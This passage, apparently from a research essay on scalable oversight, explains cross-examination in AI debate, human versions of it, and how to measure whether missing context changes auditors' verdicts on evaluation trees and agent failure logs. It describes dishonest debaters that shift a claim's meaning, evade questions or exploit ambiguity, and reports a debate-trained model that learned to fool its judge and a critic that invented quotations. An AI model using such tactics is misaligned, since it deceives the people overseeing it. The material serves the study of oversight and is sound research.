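The first round still works when the memories are unreadable. The starting point determines the correct midpoint, and in the team's example the false ending also determines a midpoint that would lead to it. These two midpoints must differ in at least one digit, so the honest debater asks for a digit where they differ and learns from the answer which half to attack.

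After another round or two, though, the disputed stretch runs between two memories that the dishonest debater has described only loosely. An enormous number of midpoints fit some version of its beginning, and an enormous number fit some version of its end, but none fits both. Each answer fixes only one digit of the midpoint and leaves the debater free to change the others, so no realistic number of questions forces the debater to commit to a midpoint that the opponent can attack.

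One reader of the write-up compared this to a more familiar situation, a game where one player thinks of a word and another asks questions about it. The first player can cheat by switching to a new word whenever the guesser gets close, as long as the new word fits every answer so far.

### Cross-examination

The cheating player would have to stop if the guesser could question an earlier version of that player, from before the guesser got close. Cross-examination provides this for debaters. It works as follows:

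1. A debater writes a claim, and the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. The debate moves on to a dispute about some part of the argument.
3. The opponent sends the saved copy a question of up to 200 characters about what the claim meant.
4. The copy replies in up to 200 characters, without knowing what has happened since it wrote the claim.
5. The opponent may repeat this a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, with a fresh copy each time.
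6. The opponent can then quote a question and its answer to the judge in place of an argument.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what the opponent quotes. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes explained that under the rule, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant if asked immediately after writing it.

The saved copy can't tell whether the opponent plans to attack *X* or the step from *X* to *Y*, so it can't pick the reading that suits it, as a copy that knew about the dispute could. If the copies consistently choose *X*<sub>1</sub>, the opponent attacks the step from *X* to *Y*. If they consistently choose *X*<sub>2</sub>, the opponent attacks *X*. If some choose one and some the other, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

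In the iceberg debate, the opponent asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air below the waterline or only the ice. Barnes and colleagues work through three possible replies:

- **Only the ice.** The opponent points out that more ice below the waterline doesn't mean more displaced water in total, so the spill doesn't follow.
- **The ice and the air.** The opponent attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes and doesn't sink.
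- **Neither, or no clear answer.** The opponent rephrases the question to meet any reasonable complaint. If the copies still avoid answering, the opponent quotes this to the judge as evidence of evasion.

The same method makes the long calculation manageable. The opponent can ask copies saved at the start of the debate about any digit at any step. If most copies would give the same value for each digit, those values amount to a complete record of the calculation, although nobody has written it out. An honest opponent can then repeatedly halve the disputed stretch until one step remains, with few enough digits for the judge to read. A dishonest debater must either stick to the record and defend a visibly wrong step, or change a digit to save the step and contradict the copies.

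Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless, because an opponent can take an argument in too many directions. Christiano described the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and Voss suggested asking the question to a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

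Researchers can use complexity theory to measure how much cross-examination adds. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which problems this judge can settle correctly if both debaters play as well as possible.

Irving and colleagues showed that ordinary debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Ordinary debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out who would win by trying every possible debate one after another, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes up.

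With cross-examination, the range of problems grows to NEXP (non-deterministic exponential time). A yes-or-no problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof can be too long for anyone to read, or even for the debaters to write out. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask about any part of the proof as if the debater had written it down in full. NEXP includes all of PSPACE and is thought to be larger.

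The result depends on several assumptions that real debates don't meet. One is that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the flaw. Barnes told Filan that this was clearly unreasonable, since even a very clever model can't solve every problem in NEXP. Without unlimited computing power, debate also faces the separate, unsolved problem of obfuscated arguments, which are too large for either side to find the flaw. Li and colleagues still called this problem a major obstacle in October 2026.

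The honest debater also has to know how the dishonest one's copies would answer. The plan is to use two copies of one model that share their activations, the numbers a model computes internally. Sharing only the trained model might not be enough, because two identical players racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own puzzle and know little about the other's.

Finally, the judge has to decide the last small claim correctly. A judge who doesn't know what "displacement" means may not see that two answers about it contradict each other.

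### What could go wrong

Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but they gave no accuracy figures for it. They also thought a dishonest strategy might defeat it, probably by mixing evasion and inconsistency.

A debater's copies could reply to every question by saying that the claim is "framed in the wrong way", and so never contradict themselves or commit to anything. The team replies that a debater needs specific claims to make an argument. If a copy refuses to say whether *C* is true, the opponent can quote the refusal as soon as the debater relies on *C*. This should work for a plain yes-or-no claim, but it is less convincing when the question really is badly framed, because an honest copy would give the same reply.

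Training could also be unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its copies give answers that are consistent with each other but unpredictable to the opponent, which is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical, teammates lose if they make different moves, and neither team can coordinate in secret. Any reasoning that leads two teammates to the same move is also available to their opponents. The researchers thought that this game has no equilibrium, meaning that under any set of strategies, at least one player would gain by changing theirs. A model training on it might keep shifting between tactics without settling on honesty.

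Another difficulty is that judges are instructed to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so anyone caught in a lie loses. This rewards complete honesty over dishonesty, but it may not reward a debater for lying a little less, so a model that starts out lying may have no gradual route to honesty. A reader suggested that such a route might exist, because if both debaters lie, the one who lies more blatantly will usually get caught first. The reader added that this depends on how judges treat a debater who proves an irrelevant point, because the other debater will say the point doesn't matter as soon as they start losing.

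### Versions for people

The method is hard to try out with human debaters because nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes.

One remedy lets the players go back when a debater's explanation of an earlier claim surprises the opponent. They return to the round in which the claim appeared, the debater confirms what it meant, and they replay the debate from there. If a debate ends without anyone going back, both players were able to predict each other's explanations, which has the same effect as committing to them in advance. A losing player could keep going back forever, so the remedy relies on the players agreeing in good faith not to abuse it.

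The other version uses two teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate. The debaters write notes, which the judge doesn't see, on what they mean. Suppose Ann suspects Ben of changing the meaning of a claim. Ben's partner reads the debate and notes up to the point where Ben made the claim, then answers the same question Ben did. Ann's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Ben's partner. If the guess is right, Ann's team wins. The researchers had not tested this version.

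Readers quickly found problems with it. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so a team that expects to lose the debate should challenge immediately, whether or not the other side has cheated. A challenge also lets one partner read the whole debate, which gives that partner information the team could exploit.

One reader suggested asking only yes-or-no questions and letting Ann win whenever Ben and his partner disagree. The reader noted that Ann could still ask something obscure and irrelevant, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, and two honest people might easily disagree. Another reader pointed out that Ben and his partner could agree to say "yes" to everything. Randomly reversing the question would prevent this. One person would have to say whether the animal is a dog, and the other whether it is not a dog. But then Ann could ask only questions that are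 easy to reverse.

### What an auditor can borrow

An auditor of a finished tree has an advantage over a debater. The child's answerer gave its answer before anybody chose which node to audit, so it couldn't adapt its wording to the auditor's objection. If the answerer is a language model and the system has stored everything it read and wrote, the auditor can restart it from the point where it answered, as often as necessary. The pointers in strong HCH also make this possible.

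For the car, the auditor could proceed like this:

1. Write down the readings of "520 km achieved" that would change the verdict on the parent's step.
2. Turn them into one question with a choice of answers, such as "Was this at −7 °C, at 23 °C, at some other temperature, or don't you know?"
3. Put the question to several fresh copies separately, changing the order of the choices.
4. Record all the answers.
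5. If the copies agree, add their reading to the subanswer. Then check again whether the subanswer is true and whether the parent's step follows from it.

As in a restatement check, the question shouldn't reveal which answer would help the parent. The auditor should also prepare a list of questions in advance, because a deceptive answerer can influence what a questioner asks next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) raises this risk for people who question a single model. It also reports on earlier experiments in which a single adviser had to defend a wrong answer half of the time. Judges were less accurate when they questioned this adviser than when they watched a debate. Where the advisers were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

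The number of copies and how the auditor handles an odd answer both matter. The table compares an evasive answerer, whose copies choose one reading 70% of the time and another 30%, with an honest one, whose copies misunderstand the question 5% of the time. The table assumes that the copies answer independently and that only two answers are possible.

| Copies questioned | Chance that an evasive answerer's copies disagree | Chance that an honest answerer's copies disagree |
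|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |

Ten copies would almost always expose the evasive answerer, but they would also produce at least one contradiction from the honest answerer 40% of the time. This is a problem under the debate rules because the opponent can choose which answer to show the judge. An auditor should count the answers instead. If nine copies answer 23 °C and one answers −7 °C, the outlier is probably a slip, while a six-to-four split means the subanswer is unclear. Even a five-to-five split doesn't prove dishonesty, because an honest answerer without enough information to determine the temperature might be guessing.

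If a model always picks its most likely next word, it will give the same answer every time, so ten identical replies are little more evidence than one. Changing the wording of the question helps. The copies may also agree on something false. If the child's answerer is trying to get the car passed and can guess what the parent needs, all ten copies may answer −7 °C. That subanswer is unambiguous but false, and the child's own auditor can catch it by opening the test report.

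When the answerer is human, someone else can use the notes to reply in their place, as with Ought's follow-up questions. If the notes don't make the answer's meaning clear, the answer needs to be rewritten.

### Cross-examination and current debate protocols

Cross-examination remains part of the theory of debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version in which a debater can at any point erase the opponent's memory of the current context and ask it to commit to whether a statement is true. The answer then goes back into the main debate. The UK AI Security Institute lists cross-examination among the alternative debate protocols in its theoretical research programme.

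We found no tests of this method on language models from 2025 or 2026, although some work uses the name "cross-examination" for other things. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses it for a procedure in which one debater works through a calculation, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that spot. The procedure doesn't involve an earlier copy of any participant.

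An older experiment, *LM vs LM* (2023), comes closer. One language model questioned another about a factual claim and then decided whether the claim was correct. The examiners asked six or seven questions on average, including follow-ups. In about half the cases where they caught a false claim, the other model had answered at least one question incorrectly. The examiner never reached a decision on 9% to 15% of claims, which the researchers counted as rejected. The experiment shows that questioning can expose inconsistencies, but it looked for factual errors, not for a debater who changes what a claim meant.

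Current debate experiments mostly use simpler rules. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tests a basic form of debate and leaves protocols that might fix its weaknesses to an appendix. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) encourages the tactic that troubled the 2019 team by instructing each debater to look for a plausible interpretation of the question that would make the assigned answer right, whether or not the debater believes it.

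*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model through debate on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained against the same judge without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers. Without a critic, she learned to fool the judge, and her accuracy fell as training went on.

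Bob also learned to exploit ambiguity. One of his main strategies was to complain about the problem's wording, for example that it didn't say whether the numbers were real or complex. The reward depended on eight separate votes by the judge, and these complaints occasionally won Bob a few votes but seldom a majority. The judge could probably dismiss them more easily than in a dispute over what counts as "cold weather", because the mathematics problems had definite answers.

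The protocol has no way to hold either side to an earlier meaning. In one version, Alice can write a rebuttal, which helped when the judge was especially weak. But she writes it after reading Bob's criticism, so if she is dishonest she can choose the most convenient reading of her solution. Questioning a copy of Alice saved before the criticism could show what her solution originally meant.

Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of criticisms because Bob otherwise won nearly every debate by swaying the judge with long ones. The limits ranged from 50 to 150 words, more than the 250 characters allowed in the 2019 debates, but they still kept Bob from explaining some points clearly. A tighter limit therefore gives a debater less room to manipulate the judge but creates more ambiguity. Cross-examination might ease this tradeoff, since most of the clarifying would happen in exchanges the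 judge doesn't have to read.

In a blog post about the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they don't need Bob to be honest, because only Alice's first answer matters once training is over. Bob's job is to attack that answer as strongly as possible, even by lying. An auditor, by contrast, has to rely on what the answerers say about their own subanswers. When the judge was weak, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. Using a program to check each quotation against her text would be faster than questioning copies of Alice.

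## Measuring how often missing context changes the verdict

Rewriting questions, auditing links and cross-examining answerers all take time. Whether a scheme needs them depends on how often its auditors would change their verdicts if given more context. A designer can measure this by repeating some audits with the extra context.

### Repeating the audit

1. List the nodes that auditors have already judged, keeping passed and failed nodes apart.
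2. Draw a random sample from each list.
3. Give each sampled node to a new auditor who doesn't know the first verdict. This auditor may open the surrounding tree and every source, but answers the same question as before: does the answer follow if the subanswers are true?
4. Count the verdicts that change.

Cases where the new auditor finds a false subanswer should be counted separately. The test should include failed nodes because missing context can also make a sound step look weak, as it often did in Ought's claim-tree experiment.

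### Why some auditors should see only the packet again

Some verdicts would change even if the second auditor read exactly what the first one did. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One changed 19 labels and the other changed 13.

The designer therefore needs a control group, in which new auditors judge a random half of the sampled nodes from the original packet alone. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (Öhman and Mohammad, 2026) used a similar comparison. Readers judged whether a word was positive or negative, first alone and then in a sentence. Their judgement changed in 56.8% of cases, compared with 19.9% for control words in sentences meant to preserve the word's usual feeling. The researchers chose words whose meaning was likely to shift, so the gap doesn't show how often context matters in ordinary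 text.

Without a control group, a designer can attribute a change to new evidence when a second look caused it. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explain failures recorded in long logs of AI agents' work. They then gave the models three more turns, with prompts to search for evidence they hadn't examined or, as a control, only to reconsider. GPT-5.5's F1 rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either kind of prompt. Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with the search prompts, but only to 0.479 with the control prompts.

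The order of the nodes can matter too. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed that several highly subjective texts in a row made the next one seem more objective. The same auditors should therefore work on both groups, with the nodes in random order.

### Fifteen failures against six

Suppose a designer samples 300 passed nodes and splits them at random into two groups:

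| | Full context | Packet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes judged again | 150 | 150 |
| Nodes that now fail | 15 | 6 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 4% |
| 95% interval | 6% to 16% | 2% to 8% |

Each interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with its sample. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The estimated effect of context is 10% − 4% = 6 percentage points. Both rates are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference combines them:

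√(0.10 × 0.90/150 + 0.04 × 0.96/150) ≈ 0.029

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 11.7 points. Context might change almost no verdicts, or nearly twice as many as estimated. This formula is approximate, and an exact test gives slightly weaker evidence of a difference. If context made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 7% of the time. With 600 nodes in each group and the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 2.9 points.

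An improvement that takes less work is to have each node judged twice, by one auditor with full context and by a different auditor with the packet alone. Suppose that, of 150 nodes, 4 fail both times, 11 fail only with full context, and 2 fail only with the packet alone. The failure rates are still 10% with full context and 4% with the packet alone, but the interval for the difference narrows to between 1.4 and 10.6 percentage points. It narrows because each node is now compared with itself, so differences in difficulty between nodes add less noise.

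All these intervals assume that the nodes are independent. If one missing temperature affects ten nodes in a tree, the designer learns little more from those ten failures than from one. Sampling one node per tree avoids this problem.

### Sorting the changed verdicts

To decide what to repair, the designer needs to know why the verdicts changed. A reviewer who has the whole tree, but doesn't know which group a node came from, can sort the changes by cause. The invented results might look like this:

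| Cause | Full context | Packet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question: it allowed readings that lead to different verdicts | 3 | 1 |
| Drifted subanswer: the parent took a clear question's answer to mean something else | 4 | 0 |
| Cancelled excerpt: another passage removed the support that a quotation seemed to give | 3 | 0 |
| Plain mistake: one of the auditors reasoned badly from what the packet contained | 5 | 5 |
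| **Total** | **15** | **6** |

Plain mistakes are equally common in both groups, so giving auditors more to read probably wouldn't reduce them. The other causes account for the whole gap of nine nodes. The order of those causes is very uncertain, though, since even the four drifted subanswers are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 7%.

Some nodes fit two causes. In the car example, the question left out the temperature and the parent then misread the answer. The reviewer can choose the earliest point where a repair would have prevented the error, which here is the question.

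When a question is unclear, a model's wrong answers can easily be mistaken for bad reasoning. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a test in which models had to find the decisive step in a failed run. When an agent had left something out, the answer key counted the point where it gave up as the decisive step, but the prompt didn't state this rule. Adding the rule to one model's prompt roughly doubled its accuracy and made none of its answers worse. Even with the rule, the model did worse than a method that always chose the last step, so the unclear question explained only part of its errors.

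### Contextualized Evaluations

No published study appears to have run this test on an evaluation tree. The closest is *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal TACL in 2025), which is about questions that people ask chatbots without saying enough about themselves. For example, the best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for someone with high blood pressure.

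The researchers sampled 3,580 questions from five collections used to test language models, and kept the 1,881 that three models agreed needed more context. Models then wrote follow-up questions with several possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" with "Yes" or "No". The researchers kept only the follow-ups that all three models considered important, an average of about nine per question. GPT-4o chose one answer to each follow-up so that the answers described a consistent situation. People who checked the follow-ups for 154 of the questions considered about 76% of them important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

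Evaluators compared responses from two models and chose the better one or declared a tie. There were three settings:

1. Neither the responding models nor the evaluators had the follow-ups.
2. Only the evaluators had them.
3. The responding models and the evaluators both had them.

Three people judged each of 100 examples for every pair of models and every setting, making 2,700 ratings in all. Five language models also judged each pair.

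Malaviya and colleagues report that context raised agreement by 3 to 10 percentage points, measured as the average share of evaluators who chose the majority answer. When only the evaluators received context, agreement rose by 2.7 to 5.3 points among people and by 7.8 to 10.6 points among model judges. All the increases among model judges were statistically significant, but none among people were. When the responding models also received the context, one of the three increases among people was significant.

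The rankings changed as well. Each cell below gives the percentage of wins for the first model and then the second, with ties making up the rest:

| Models compared | Evaluators | No context | Context for evaluators only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | Models | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
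| | Models | 47.4–47.1 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | Models | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

The second setting is the relevant one for an auditor because only what the evaluator reads changes. In that setting, model judges reversed all three rankings, although one had been almost a tie. People reversed none there and two in the third setting, where the responses had also changed.

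Context also reduced the share of evaluators' reasons that were based on surface qualities, such as style or length, by 5 to 7 points.

The study differs from an audit of an evaluation tree in several ways. Its follow-ups describe one invented user out of many possible ones, whereas a tree's missing context already exists in its other nodes and documents. Evaluators chose between two responses instead of deciding whether a conclusion followed. The researchers also selected questions that needed context, so their results don't show how often a random node would need it.

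The instructions changed along with the context. People who received the follow-ups had to check whether each response met every condition in them before choosing a winner, so some of the extra agreement may have come from the shared checklist. Greater agreement also doesn't prove greater accuracy, since two auditors who miss the same temperature will agree.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent's log

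Researchers who look for the cause of an AI agent's failure, much like the auditor, must choose how much of the log to show the judge. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from systems in which several agents work together. They asked GPT-4o to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

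The model either read the whole log at once or went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it saw. On logs from automatically generated systems, with the task's correct answer supplied, it identified the right agent 54% of the time when it read the whole log and 35% when it read step by step. It found the decisive step more often when reading step by step (25.5%) than when reading the whole log (12.5%). On logs from a hand-built system, combining the methods raised the rate of finding the decisive step from 7.9% to 12.3%. The model first chose an agent from the whole log, then searched only that agent's steps.

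One of these methods makes the model commit to the first apparent mistake, so they differ in more than the amount of context. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the method the same and removed information from 220 failure logs. With full logs, the judge found the right step 28% of the time and the right agent 62% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 16% and 51%. Removing only the inputs, which include the instructions each agent received, lowered step accuracy to 18%. This supports putting each child's question in the packet along with its answer.

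Missing context can leave a verdict unchanged but make the reason for it wrong. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) showed five models different versions of the same artificial runs, some with a planted fault. When a version hid what the agents had decided but kept the final status, the models still recognised almost every failure. However, they found where the fault began at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 34% to 97% when they saw the full record, and usually blamed a later symptom instead. A repeat audit should therefore record each auditor's reason as well as the verdict.

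Zhu and Pu also tested whether models notice when they can't tell where a fault originated. They built pairs of faults with different origins but identical visible records, so the only correct reply was that the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed records, Claude Opus 5 named an origin in 12.5% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Asking auditors whether they had enough context is therefore no substitute for judging the nodes again.

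The result alone often doesn't explain a failure. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) reports that an agent's final answer was enough for a complete diagnosis in only 14 of 216 failed runs. Other records added information about the failure in 202 of those runs.

A packet can also combine detail with an overview. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave a model one segment of a log in full, summaries of the others, and a map of how the steps depended on each other. On the failures that Zhang and colleagues had collected, it found the exact step 52.7% of the time, versus 44.6% when it treated each log as a single segment. Accuracy fell to 40.2% when the final judge received the same steps without the links showing how errors had spread. An auditor may therefore benefit from knowing how nodes are connected as well as what they contain. On the longest logs, with 33 to 130 steps, the full method's accuracy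 was only 17.2%.

### When the fuller verdict is worse

More reading can make a verdict less accurate. Raj and colleagues saw GPT-5.5's score on short logs, where there was little left to find, fall from 0.516 to 0.437 after repeated prompts to search further. Auditors who know that the test measures how often verdicts change may also feel pressure to find a fault. They can also get tired, or run out of time as Relay's players did.

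Even irrelevant material can change verdicts. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models whether a phrase in a sentence was literal or figurative, and told them to ignore any accompanying picture. Adding a picture that matched the meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and one that contradicted it changed 19.4%. Agreement with human labels stayed at about 54% because the helpful and harmful changes cancelled out. A designer can check for this effect by giving a third group the packet plus unrelated documents of similar length.

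The opposite problem is an auditor that ignores what it reads. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that model judges kept most of their verdicts even when the context contained new information. A low rate of changed verdicts is reassuring only if the auditors can use context when it matters. The designer can test this with a few nodes like the car's, where the documents are known to reverse the answer.

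A verdict reached with more context can also be wrong. Even with complete logs, Zhang and colleagues' expert annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. A separate panel should therefore review each changed verdict without knowing which auditor had more context, though it can't correct errors that no document reveals. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) reports a similar comparison for labels describing how much AI could affect various jobs. Reference material mainly changed borderline labels, and evaluators usually preferred the new ones.

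### Looking for rare, serious failures

A random sample is poor at finding rare failures. If one passed node in 1,000 hides a serious error, a sample of 150 has only a 14% chance of including such a node, and the designer would need to sample nearly 3,000 for a 95% chance. Finding no serious errors in a sample of 150 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

Sampling is more efficient when it concentrates on nodes where an error would do the most damage or seems most likely, such as those that alone determine the top answer or that compare figures from different documents. The designer then has to weight each group's result by its share of passed nodes. Suppose that 5% of passed nodes are high-risk, and that context overturns 12 of 100 sampled from that group and 4 of 100 from the rest. The overall rate is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.4%, whereas pooling the samples would give 8%.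 Each group also needs its own control, as before.

Planting errors provides more cases, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a simple program that scored each step's wording without comparing it with other steps. In one collection of agent logs, the program found 65.7% of planted errors and GPT-4.1 found 48.1%. On naturally occurring failures, the program found 20.0% and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. The two kinds of failure came from different types of task, which may explain part of the reversal. Past failures from real trees are therefore a safer test of whether an auditor uses the surrounding context.
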